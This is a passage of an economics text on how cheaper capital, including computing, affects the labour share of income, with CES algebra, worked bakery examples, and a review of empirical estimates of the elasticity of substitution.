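
Firms would still face learning costs during such a pause if they kept installing a lot of new equipment, as they did with computers in early 2026.

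## How a cheaper machine changes the split of income

Most of the previous section's growth calculations use a Cobb-Douglas production function, which fixes labour's share of income (at 70 per cent in Greenwood and colleagues' version) however cheap machines become. To study whether cheaper capital lowers the labour share, economists need a production function in which that share can change.

### How readily firms swap workers for machines

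The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage rise in capital per worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. The bakery company from the opening section employs 100 workers at 18 dollars an hour and rents 50 ovens at 24 dollars an hour. If the rent on an oven falls to 19.20 dollars and the wage stays at 18, labour becomes 25 per cent more expensive relative to ovens. If σ is 0, every oven needs exactly two bakers, and the company keeps 50 ovens for its 100 workers. If σ is 1, it uses 62.5 ovens per 100 workers, and if σ is 1.25, it uses about 66.

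The company used to spend 1,200 dollars an hour on ovens. At the new rent it spends 960 if σ is 0, 1,200 if σ is 1 and 1,269 if σ is 1.25. Capital's income is the rent per oven times the number of ovens, and a cheaper oven lowers the rent and raises the number. When σ is 1 the two changes cancel. When σ is above 1, firms add so many ovens that owners earn more relative to workers despite the lower rent, and when it is below 1, firms add too few to offset the lower rent.

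The production function with a constant elasticity of substitution puts this into a formula:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on capital. As σ approaches 1, it turns into the Cobb-Douglas function. The marginal product of capital is $\alpha(Y/K)^{1/\sigma}$, and competition makes it equal to $R/P$, the user cost of capital divided by the price of output. Solving for the capital used per unit of output and then multiplying by $R/P$ gives the capital share:

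$$\frac{K}{Y} = \alpha^{\sigma}\left(\frac{R}{P}\right)^{-\sigma}, \qquad s_K = \frac{RK}{PY} = \alpha^{\sigma}\left(\frac{R}{P}\right)^{1-\sigma}.$$

Suppose capital starts with 35 per cent of income, the user cost falls by 25 per cent relative to the price of output, and total hours of work stay the same. Once firms have adjusted, the outcomes are:

| σ | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
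|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | +76% | +23% | 65% → 62.4% | +18% |
| 1 | +56% | +17% | 65% → 65% | +17% |
| 0.7 | +35% | +11% | 65% → 67.9% | +16% |

The wage rises by about a sixth in every row, whether the labour share falls, stays the same or rises. Of every 100 dollars of output, 35 pay for capital, so a 25 per cent lower user cost saves 8.75 dollars before firms change how they produce. Firms compete for workers until this saving has gone into pay, which raises the 65-dollar wage bill by 13.5 per cent. Using more of the cheaper machines saves a little more, especially when σ is high, so the wage rises most in the row where the labour share falls.

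By the same formula, a 10 per cent rise in the user cost, as might happen in a long shortage, would raise the labour share to 65.8 per cent with σ at 1.25 and lower it to 64 per cent with σ at 0.7. The wage would fall by about 5 per cent in both cases.

### When the premises fail

The table assumes competition, constant returns, a required return on saving that does not move, and only one kind of capital and one kind of labour. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, drop the first of these by letting firms charge a markup $\mu$. They also allow for capital-augmenting progress, $B$. Their formula becomes

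$$1-\mu s_L = \alpha^{\sigma}\left(\frac{\mu R}{BP}\right)^{1-\sigma}.$$

A one-third rise in $B$ has the same effect on the labour share as a 25 per cent fall in $R$. Labour taxes and labour supply do not appear in the formula, so in this model they cannot change the share in the long run.

If capital gets 25 per cent cheaper and firms start to charge 10 per cent above cost, the wage rises by only about 1 per cent, compared with 16 to 18 per cent without the markup. The labour share ends up between 57.5 and 61 per cent, depending on σ. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared two economies with the same fall in the labour share and found large welfare gains when cheaper investment goods caused the fall, but modest losses when rising markups did. A falling labour share is therefore a poor guide to how workers are doing unless one knows the cause.

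Constant returns fail if production depends on something that firms cannot buy more of. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) gives the example of robots that need a rare earth. The owners of the rare earth could then capture the gain from cheaper robots.

The required return matters because it is part of the user cost. The accelerator in the earlier user cost example costs 0.13 a year to use when its price stays at 1 and the required return is 8 per cent. If its price drops to 0.75 and stays there, the cost falls to 0.0975. But if savers then demand a return of 12.3 per cent, the cost rises back to 0.13 and savers receive the whole benefit. This case doesn't arise in Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, where the long-run return depends only on how patient households are.

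With several kinds of labour, the result holds only for the average wage. Caselli and Manning prove that better technology raises the average wage as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumption goods, the interest rate is constant, markets are competitive, and returns to scale are constant. At least one group of workers must gain, but others can lose. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain.

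### Can more capital lower the wage?

When technology is fixed, more capital per worker raises wages. If output per worker is $f(k)$, where $k$ is capital per worker, the wage is what remains after paying for capital, $w = f(k) - kf'(k)$. Its slope is $-kf''(k)$, which is positive because each extra machine adds less output than the one before. The owner of an extra machine receives what it adds to output, but the extra machine also slightly lowers the rent on all existing machines, and that lost rent goes to workers.

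*Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives this proof and then shows how its conclusion can fail. Abundant capital can lead firms to automate work that people used to do. In the paper's examples, this automation can lower the wage by more than the extra capital raises it. In its growth model, a higher saving rate increases automation and reduces the wage at first. It can also slow later wage growth, although wages still rise in the long run.

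Caselli and Manning allow for any kind of technical improvement, but they differ from Acemoglu's basic model on whether the wage can fall because they make a different assumption about capital. Output equals wages plus the payment for capital, so if the wage falls and output does not, the rent on capital must rise. Caselli and Manning rule out that rise by fixing the interest rate, while Acemoglu's basic model fixes the amount of capital and lets its rent rise. Which assumption fits better depends on whether people save enough, fast enough, to supply the capital that automation requires.

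*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes a similar result in its model of AI. More AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, σ, exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ exceeds about 3.03. Between those values, the wage rises while the labour share falls.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, make a bolder claim, that the labour share in rich countries is too high for workers' own good. The wage equals the labour share, $\lambda$, times output per hour. Automation that cuts the share by 1 per cent therefore raises pay if it raises output per hour by more than 1 per cent. Assuming competition and constant returns, they prove that the wage-maximising share depends only on capital per hour of work. In the Cobb-Douglas case,

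$$w = A\lambda k^{1-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{1}{\ln k}.$$

Autor and Kausik estimate that the actual share is above this level in the United States and in all eleven other countries they study. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the share would raise the average wage in the United States by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounts for 16 per cent of real wage growth there between 1954 and 2019.

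The theorem is sound, but the estimates depend on the unit in which capital is measured. If an economy has 200 dollars of capital per hour of work ($k$) and a labour share of 60 per cent, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that a 1 per cent fall in the share raises the wage by about 2.2 per cent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, so that $k$ is 0.2, the formula implies that the same fall in the share lowers the wage by about 2 per cent.

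The equation implies that automation has no effect on output when $k$ equals 1, so its result depends on whether capital per hour is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. Autor and Kausik's version for other values of σ has the same property. Whether automation raises pay depends on how much better machines are at the work they take over, which the labour share and capital stock do not measure. Autor and Kausik also warn that their result does not apply if market power caused the labour share to fall, because the wage would then fall too.

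### If computing became almost free

Computing is the part of capital whose price might approach zero. Suppose it starts with a 3 per cent share of income and its user cost falls by 27 per cent a year, the average fall in Luduvice and Pinheiro's accelerator index. Here σ measures substitution between computing and a fixed quantity of all other inputs, which combine labour, buildings and other machines.

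| σ | Computing's share of income after 20 years | After 40 years | Income of everything else after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.1 times as high |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 1.5 times as high |
| 1.25 | 14% | 70% | 107 times as high |

With σ at 0.7, further falls in the price of computing eventually have little effect. Even free computing would raise the income of everything else by only about 11 per cent in total, because a hospital with unlimited computing still needs nurses and beds. With σ at 1, income grows by about 1 per cent a year for as long as the price keeps falling. With σ at 1.25, computing's share reaches 100 per cent after about 45 years, when its cost has fallen by a factor of 1.2 million. Computers alone can then produce output, including more computers, for less than it sells for, so nothing in the model limits growth.

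The last two rows are very far apart even though their values of σ differ only slightly, and σ is hard to estimate. It may also change as the price falls a millionfold. For example, it could be high while firms computerise their accounts and low once only work such as nursing is left, or it could start low and rise if machines become able to nurse.

A low σ also protects labour's share less than the table suggests. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share tends to 100 per cent even when the tasks in production are poor substitutes for one another, because machines keep taking over more tasks. A low elasticity between tasks keeps labour's share high only if some tasks still need people.

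### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether explosive growth has begun. His model has a constant amount of labour, information capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of 1.25. Machines produce output, which pays for more and better machines, so the growth rate keeps rising. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital receives nearly all income by then, but wages are growing by 200 per cent a year in year 80. With σ below 1, growth in output per person falls to zero instead.

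From this he derived six tests and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of them and is updated monthly. Its ratings below date from July 2026.

| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford lab |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, because current and consistent estimates are hard to get |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
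| Rising capital share | Positive, about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the effect could go either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, over 100 years away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity growth that the accounts miss | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular estimates |

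A capital share that only continues its earlier rise can receive the lab's top rating, "strong evidence," because the lab compares each series with the range expected if it had stayed near its 2010 trend level. In its own note, the lab describes a continuing trend, and it sees no decisive evidence of a transformation overall.

Nordhaus's projected date has also barely moved. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. He counted all income other than pay as capital's and found that its share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, which put the date at about 2100. The official labour share for the second quarter of 2026 puts capital's share, measured this way, at 47 per cent. At the same pace it would reach 80 per cent in about 2096. Extending the trend in a straight line is a poor way to forecast the date, though,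 because in the model the share rises slowly for decades before it speeds up. Some of the rise may also come from higher markups, which have nothing to do with σ.

The productivity evidence is newer and more disputed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objects in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the rise has come mainly from falling hours, whereas output growth drove the acceleration of the 1990s from its first year. Nordhaus's model predicts faster output growth, so productivity that rises mainly because people work fewer hours is weak evidence for it.

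Nordhaus and the Stanford lab disagree about the capital-output ratio partly because they have different measures of capital in mind. Nordhaus counts capital in units of performance. When σ is above 1, that stock grows faster than output, so the ratio rises towards a ceiling. The Stanford lab expects each unit of capital to produce more and more, which lowers the ratio. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio can rise when capital is measured by performance and fall when it is measured by the number of machines, ignoring their improvement.

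Cheaper computing could also speed up growth if households spent a rising share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus checked this with 89 categories of US consumption going back to 1929. Categories with rapidly falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. The share spent on information goods as a group, however, rose as their prices fell.

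### Why steady growth seems to need σ equal to one

A steady fall in the price of capital is a problem for growth theory. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that only certain kinds of technical progress are compatible with balanced growth. *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) extends his theorem to falling capital prices. When machines steadily become cheaper or more productive and schooling does not change, an economy can grow at a constant rate with constant income shares only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 1.

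Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a year and machines become about 3 per cent cheaper each year. On a balanced path, the stock of machines grows by about 5 per cent a year. Unless σ is 1, the income shares stay constant only if effective labour (hours multiplied by their productivity) grows as fast as the machines. With constant returns, output would then also grow by about 5 per cent. This contradicts the assumed 2 per cent, so a balanced path with constant shares is impossible unless σ is 1.

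Grossman and colleagues report that the relative price of US investment goods fell by 2 per cent a year between 1947 and 2013. If the user cost fell at that rate from 1947 to 2000, the share formula implies that a capital share of 35 per cent would have become 25 per cent with σ at 0.7 and 46 per cent with σ at 1.25. In fact, US income shares were very stable until about 2000. That stability suggests σ was 1, but most estimates put it below 1.

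Grossman and colleagues suggest that rising education resolves the conflict. They write output as

$$Y = F\left(D^{a}K,\; D^{-b}L\right),$$

where $D$ is the fraction of life that people have left for work after their schooling, $K$ includes any improvement in machines, $L$ includes any improvement in labour, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers. When people study longer, $D$ falls. The same machines then count for less effective capital, and the same hours count for more effective labour. Cheap machines make effective capital abundant, which lowers its share when σ is below 1, and schooling makes it scarce again.

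In this model, more capital raises the value of schooling proportionally more than the value of raw labour, so people have a reason to study longer. Their choices keep the ratio of effective capital to effective labour constant, which keeps the income shares constant too. For a given level of schooling, σ is below 1, but once schooling has adjusted, the economy behaves as if it had a Cobb-Douglas production function. The balanced-growth formula from the previous section still holds, with capital's constant share in place of its exponent.

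This solution works only if the production function has exactly this form. Otherwise, schooling offsets too much or too little of the fall in machine prices. Grossman and colleagues accept that this is a knife-edge condition but reply that every model of balanced growth has one. Schooling must also keep rising, so each generation spends a smaller part of its life at work. If schooling levels off while machines keep getting cheaper, the capital share starts to fall.

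In a version of the theory where people of different ages work side by side, Grossman and colleagues found that the capital share rises when investment-specific progress slows and capital prices fall less quickly. By their calculation, a slowdown of one percentage point a year could account for much or all of the rise in the US capital share after 2000. Karabarbounis and Neiman instead attribute about half of the worldwide fall in the labour share to capital goods becoming cheaper. The two explanations require σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to lie on different sides of 1.

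## Did cheaper capital lower the labour share?

For most of the late twentieth century, American workers received about 63 per cent of what the business sector produced, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. In the third quarter of 2026 they received 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Cheaper machines can explain such a fall only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1, and most economists who have estimated σ have found it to be lower.

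### Where and when the share fell

Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the US labour share peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960. According to Garga and Olivei, in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, the share was relatively stable for almost five decades, fell sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, levelled off in the decade after the Great Recession, and has fallen again since the pandemic. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent. Phillips gives 53.7 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the first of two consecutive record lows in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

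Part of the drop from 53.7 to 52.8 is probably a revision of the earlier figures. Labour costs per unit of output rose slightly in that quarter, so business prices would have had to rise by about 2 per cent in three months to lower the share that much. The direction is clearer over the year to the third quarter, when output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent and hourly pay, adjusted for consumer inflation, by only 0.7 per cent, while nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent.

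Practically all of the fall in the US labour share came from changes within industries, not from a shift towards industries that pay workers a smaller share. Karabarbounis compared the average labour share in 20 US industries before and after 2004 and found a decline in 16 of them. It fell by 14 percentage points in wholesale trade, 12 in manufacturing and 5 in health care. Liberty Street Economics also found that changes within industries account for practically all of the fall in the share of wages and salaries alone in the periods around the last three recessions.

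The labour share fell in other countries too. Karabarbounis has data from 1980 to 2019 for 27 countries that produce about half of the world's output. Their average share, weighted by country size, fell by 5.9 points. Among the 16 largest economies, the share rose only in Brazil, the United Kingdom and Russia. Karabarbounis argues that it is unlikely to have fallen for unrelated reasons in countries as different as India and the United States. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, point out that the size of the global fall is still disputed, partly because some countries count the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves as corporate income.

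### What Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated

Karabarbounis and Neiman made the best-known case that cheaper capital lowered the labour share. They assembled corporate labour shares for 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012, and found a downward trend in 42 of them. Of the statistically significant trends, 37 were downward and 9 upward. The global labour share fell by about 5 percentage points, while the price of investment goods relative to consumption goods fell by about 25 per cent.

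Two trends that move together prove little, so Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries with one another. In the share formula from the previous section, capital's share changes in proportion to its user cost raised to the power $1-\sigma$. If the user cost follows the price of investment goods, then

$$\hat s_{K,j} = a + (1-\sigma)\,\hat p_j + e_j,$$

where $\hat s_{K,j}$ is the growth of capital's share in country $j$, $\hat p_j$ is the growth of its relative price of investment goods, and $e_j$ covers everything else that differs between countries. The constant $a$ absorbs whatever all countries have in common.

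If σ is 1.25 and two countries both start with a labour share of 65 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of investment goods lowers the share by 0.9 percentage points in one, and a 30 per cent fall lowers it by 3.3 points in the other. If σ is 1, neither fall changes the share. The estimate of σ comes from such differences between countries, so the global fall in the labour share, which is part of $a$, does not affect it. If the share had fallen everywhere, but least where the relative price of investment goods fell most, the method would have put σ below 1.

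In the data, countries with larger falls in investment prices also had larger falls in the labour share, and the estimate of σ was about 1.25. At that value, the 25 per cent fall in user cost from the previous section's example lowers the labour share by 2.6 points, from 65 to 62.4 per cent. This is roughly half of the 5-point global decline, so other causes must account for the rest.

Karabarbounis and Neiman tested whether three factors could have biased their results. Markups might have risen most where the price of capital fell most, which would lower the labour share there even if σ were 1. They estimated markups from investment rates, found that markups had generally risen, and got nearly the same σ after allowing for them. Capital-augmenting progress might also have been fastest in those countries, but if it followed the pattern of measured productivity growth, it inflated the estimate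 of σ by less than 0.05. When they allowed for skilled and unskilled labour, cheaper capital still explained about half of the decline in the labour share.

None of these tests accounts for trade. Grossman and Oberfield point out that many countries import most of their capital goods, so opening to trade makes machines cheaper and changes the demand for labour at the same time. A country that lowers its import barriers may get cheaper lathes and lose its clothing factories to foreign competition. The regression would attribute the lost factory wages to the cheaper lathes.

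### The price of a machine and its rent

Firms respond to the cost of using a machine, which depends on the return that savers require as well as on the machine's price. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, object that Karabarbounis and Neiman use the price of investment goods as a proxy for that cost. The proxy is valid only once an economy has fully adjusted to the new price.

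During the adjustment, firms build up their capital and consumption grows. People whose consumption is about to grow have less reason to save, so they require a higher return. As growth slows, the required return falls back. The rent on a machine therefore falls more slowly than its price and keeps falling after the price has levelled off.

Suppose a researcher's data begin late in this process, and that over her sample the price of machines falls by only 2 per cent but the rent falls by 8 per cent. If the true σ is 1.05, capital's share grows by about 0.4 per cent. Dividing this growth by the fall in rent gives 0.05 for σ − 1, which is correct, but dividing it by the fall in price gives 0.2, and so an estimate of 1.2 for σ.

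Glover and Short built a better stand-in for the rent by combining investment prices with consumption growth. Across their main estimates, σ averaged 0.973, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1. At that value, a 25 per cent fall in user cost would have raised the labour share by about 0.3 points.

Glover and Short's correction for consumption growth cannot explain the whole disagreement, however. They argue that leaving out consumption growth pushes an estimate of σ further from 1 on whichever side the true value lies, so the omission could not turn a true value of 0.97 into an estimate of 1.25. In their main sample of countries, σ was below 1 even without the correction, and the correction brought it closer to 1. Much of the gap must therefore come from the choice of countries, years and data sources. They also report that the International Monetary Fund, which used investment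 prices alone, found a σ above 1 in rich countries and below 1 in emerging economies.

Comparing countries gives no firm answer on whether cheaper capital lowered the labour share. The results change with the sample, and the estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, both above and below 1, are close enough to 1 for small errors to matter.

### Estimates from plants and industries

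Most other methods put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Studies that follow one country over time usually find this, but Karabarbounis and Neiman cite a reason to distrust them. When researchers simulated economies with σ above 1 and applied the usual time-series methods to the artificial data, the estimates were much too low.

That criticism does not touch estimates built up from individual plants. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used records of US manufacturing plants and found a σ for the whole sector well below 1, which Glover and Short regard as the most precise approach where the data exist. When capital gets cheaper, each plant uses more of it, and plants that already use a lot of capital can cut their prices and win customers from the others. The total response combines the two:

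$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}} + \chi\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how strongly customers switch between plants when their prices diverge, and $\chi$ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. If all plants use the same mix, $\chi$ is zero. With invented values of 0.5 for the plants' own elasticity, 4 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.1 for $\chi$, the total elasticity is 0.85. For the total to reach 1.25, $\chi$ would have to more than double.

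Karabarbounis and Neiman point out in a later summary of their work that their σ includes shifts of business between firms and industries, so it can exceed 1 even if the typical firm's labour share is stable or rising. The formula shows that this is possible, but Oberfield and Raval also counted those shifts and still estimated a σ below 1. Their estimate is for American manufacturing, so σ could be higher in services or in other countries.

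Joachim Hubmer found that US industries that rely more on equipment than on buildings had larger falls in their labour shares, and concluded that σ is above 1. But industries hire from the same labour market, and Grossman and Oberfield reply that comparing them leaves out the effect of wages rising in every industry.

To illustrate their argument, suppose σ is 0.7 and a new technique lets some firms get 10 per cent more out of each hour of work. At unchanged wages, those firms' labour share falls from 60 to 59.3 per cent, so a comparison of firms would suggest that the technique lowers the labour share. Once all firms have adopted it and competition has raised wages by 10 per cent, the share returns to 60 per cent. Hubmer's comparison could therefore be accurate for industries but wrong for the economy as a whole. Country comparisons avoid most of this problem because wages adjust within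 each country.

If σ is below 1, the fall in the labour share needs another explanation. Bunker (2015) describes one proposed by Robert Lawrence and, separately, by Oberfield and Raval. In their account, technology has made workers more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers. Capital then becomes scarce relative to labour, and when the two are poor substitutes, capital's share of income rises. With σ at 0.7 and a labour share of 65 per cent, a 20 per cent rise in effective labour per unit of capital lowers the labour share to 63.2 per cent.

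This explanation depends on capital remaining scarce. A higher return should attract investment until capital has caught up, and Grossman and Oberfield show that the labour and capital shares then go back to their original levels. Lawrence's account therefore holds only if investment lagged behind for decades, even though machines were getting cheaper.

### Capital income and pure profit

If cheaper machines explain the fall in the labour share, the share of income that workers lost should have gone to pay for the use of machines. The national accounts combine that payment with pure profit, so checking this requires an estimate of what it costs to use capital.

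Suppose firms produce 100 dollars of output, pay 60 in wages and own capital worth 200. If using the capital for a year costs 20 per cent of its value, capital costs are 40 and there is no profit. If it costs 15 per cent, capital costs are 30 and profit is 10. A difference of a few percentage points in the assumed rate therefore determines whether a fall in the labour share is attributed to machines or to market power.

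Simcha Barkai estimated the return on capital from real interest rates adjusted for risk, which were very high in the 1980s and have fallen since. By that calculation, capital's share of income fell alongside labour's and profit rose. Critics reply that interest rates swing too much to be a plausible measure of what capital earns. Karabarbounis and Neiman later called the income left after wages and estimated capital costs "factorless income". According to Grossman and Oberfield, the pair considered unmeasured capital, rising markups and errors in the assumed return as explanations, found none fully satisfactory, and judged errors in the return the most likely.

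Their own work supports part of the profit explanation, however. They estimated payments to capital from investment spending and found that capital's share had risen less than it would have if substitution had caused the entire fall in the labour share. They concluded that profits and markups were important in the half of the fall that cheaper capital doesn't explain. A modest rise in markups would be enough. If firms go from charging exactly their cost to charging 8 per cent above it, a labour share of 65 per cent falls to about 60 even if no firm changes its machines.

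### Gross and net shares

Cheaper machines and lower interest rates both reduce the user cost of capital, but Karabarbounis and Neiman show in their work on depreciation that they can have opposite effects on the net labour share, which is labour's share of income after subtracting depreciation. Accounting for depreciation is therefore one way to tell the two causes apart.

In the example below, σ is 1.25, capital loses 10 per cent of its value a year, and owners initially require a return of 5 per cent. Each change lowers the user cost by a quarter.

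| | At the start | Machines 25% cheaper | Required return falls from 5% to 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross labour share | 65% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Depreciation as a share of output | 23% | 25% | 33% |
| Net labour share | 85% | 83% | 94% |

When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them, but each one costs less to replace, so depreciation rises only a little. When the required return falls, firms add the same number of machines, but each one costs as much to replace as before. Depreciation then takes up so much of output that owners receive little net income.

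In US corporations between 1975 and 2012, the gross labour share fell by 4.7 percentage points and the net labour share by 2.6. Since both fell, lower interest rates alone cannot be the cause. Cheaper capital could have lowered both shares, but so could higher markups.

The net figures also weaken the premise that something unusual has happened to the US labour share. Grossman and Oberfield report that the net share in nonfinancial corporations rose between 1940 and 1980 before it fell, so its level in the 2010s was not unprecedented. Machines have been getting cheaper since the 1940s, so an explanation based on their price would have to account for that rise too. Grossman and Oberfield add that, at least in the United States, the labour share is well below its level of the 1970s and 1980s by every measure.

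### Rival causes

Several studies link falling labour shares to the growth of a few large firms in each industry. David Autor and colleagues, who call these superstar firms, argue that a large firm spreads its fixed costs, such as headquarters staff, over more sales and so pays out a smaller share of its revenue in wages. When customers move to such firms, the industry's labour share falls even if no firm has changed how it pays or produces.

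Grossman and Oberfield report that industries where sales became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth and more patents. This suggests that the leading firms grew at least partly because they were better, and that technology helped make them dominant. *Welfare gains from technology substantially reduced by tech-driven rise in market power* (Horwich 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, describes research with a similar finding. In that research, technology since 1980 raised productivity in fewer and fewer firms, markups rose sharply at the leading firms, and the cost of new technology kept potential competitors out. If that is right, dividing the fall in the labour share between technology and market power treats one process as two separate causes.

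Offshoring is another possible explanation for the fall in the labour share. Glover and Short cite a study by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, which found that the share fell most in US industries that faced the strongest growth in import competition. In the simplest trade theory, the labour share should rise in a country with many workers and little capital when it starts exporting goods that rich countries used to make, but the share also fell in China, India and Mexico. Offshoring could still lower the share in both countries if the work that moves uses little capital by American standards but a lot by Mexican ones. Even so, it explains the fall in American manufacturing more convincingly than the fall worldwide or in US health care and education.

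Weaker unions are a plausible explanation for the fall in the labour share in the United States, but Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the share also fell in all the Scandinavian countries, where unions have traditionally been strong.

A change in accounting rules that counts research and software as investment lowers the measured labour share without changing anyone's pay. Suppose a firm sells 100 dollars of goods and pays 65 in wages, including 5 to staff who write its software. Under the old rules, its output was 100 and its labour share 65 per cent. The new rules also count the software as output, so output is 105 and the labour share 61.9 per cent. The gap between the two measures widens as firms spend more on software and research.

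When Dongya Koh and colleagues recalculated the US labour share under the old rules, it was still low but well inside its range over the past century. Karabarbounis defends the new rules because spending on assets such as software produces income in later years, as a machine does. If he is right, the old rules miss a real shift of income towards the owners of software. The accounting change would still not explain why firms invest so much more in software. Falling computer prices are one possible explanation.

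Some of the income that statisticians classify as profit is pay in another form. Matthew Smith and colleagues, cited by Grossman and Oberfield, estimate that changes in how American business owners report their income for tax purposes account for 1.6 percentage points of the fall in the corporate labour share.

Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the published explanations, taken together, account for the fall in the labour share several times over. One reason they give is that many studies measure proximate causes, such as concentration and automation, that may have a common origin. Another is that researchers have more to gain from finding a force that lowers the share than one that raises it, so the offsetting forces get less attention. Cheaper capital, like the other proposed causes, may therefore have lowered the share, but by less than studies of it estimate.

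### A test of timing

The share formula gives a rough prediction of how much falling equipment prices should have lowered the labour share in the United States. The prediction uses a σ of 1.25 between equipment and all other inputs. It starts each period with equipment earning 17 per cent of income, as in Greenwood and colleagues' model, and has labour and structures lose income share in proportion to their size. In the official prices that Moura used, equipment became 0.4 per cent cheaper a year until 1977 and about 3 per cent cheaper a year after that. With Gordon's correction, it became about 3 per cent cheaper a year throughout. The last column shows Karabarbounis's trend for the corporate sector.

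| Period | Predicted fall per decade, official prices | Predicted fall per decade, with Gordon's correction | Actual fall per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1970 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1971–1995 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1996–2022 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 3.3 points |

Either set of prices implies a gradual decline in the labour share that was well under way by the 1980s. The corporate labour share instead stayed almost flat for fifty years and then fell almost three times as fast as predicted. So even if σ is 1.25, cheaper equipment explains little more than a third of the American fall since the mid-1990s, and something must have offset its effect before then.

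Hubmer suggests that rising incomes offset the effect of cheaper equipment on the labour share until about 1980, because people spent more of their income on labour-intensive services as they grew richer. This is plausible, but the shift in spending would have to cancel the effect of cheaper equipment almost exactly for decades and then weaken around 1980.

Karabarbounis and Neiman can also answer that their claim is about the world, where the timing fits better. Investment prices began to fall faster in the early 1980s, at about the same time as the global labour share began to decline. Their estimate of σ also doesn't rely on American timing, since it compares trends across countries. The timing test is therefore stronger evidence against cheaper capital as the explanation for the American decline than for the global one.

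The timing of changes in the American labour share matches the price of computers better than the price of equipment as a whole. The official price of computers fell fastest around 1998, about when the labour share began to drop. In the 2010s computer prices fell much more slowly and the labour share levelled off, although equipment as a whole continued to get cheaper relative to consumer goods. This pattern would make sense if computers replace workers more readily than other machines do. But two turning points are weak evidence, and China's entry into world trade and the growth of dominant firms date from the same years.

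Several theories have trouble explaining the plateau. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* interprets it as a sign that some causes of the earlier fall had largely faded. If so, the latest fall must come from a new cause or the return of an old one.

### The fall since the pandemic

Cheaper capital is a weak explanation for the latest fall in the labour share. The price of computers bought by US firms was roughly flat in dollars between 2021 and 2024 and has risen since. Equipment was still getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for part of that time. If its relative price fell by 3 per cent a year from 2019 to 2023, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25, the labour share would have fallen by about 0.4 points. Liberty Street Economics found that the share was 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic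 level even before the two record lows.

In the year to early 2026, the price of business equipment rose at least as fast as consumer prices, and the labour share continued to fall. The price change is too small to test the value of σ, although its direction is consistent with a σ below 1, where more expensive capital lowers the labour share. A 1 per cent rise in the relative price of equipment would move the labour share by less than 0.05 percentage points for any σ between 0.7 and 1.25. A shortage of a year or two has little effect on the national labour share, although it can matter a great deal to the firms that make memory chips.

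If official prices miss some of the improvement in AI hardware, cheaper computing could explain part of the fall in the labour share in 2025 and 2026, but hardly the start of the decline, when AI equipment was a small part of the capital stock. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains came before AI could have had much effect (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

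The ordinary business cycle explains some of the fall. Liberty Street Economics observes that before 2000 the labour share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. The years since 2019 have followed the first part of that pattern. But the labour share did not rise late in either of the two expansions between 2001 and 2019.

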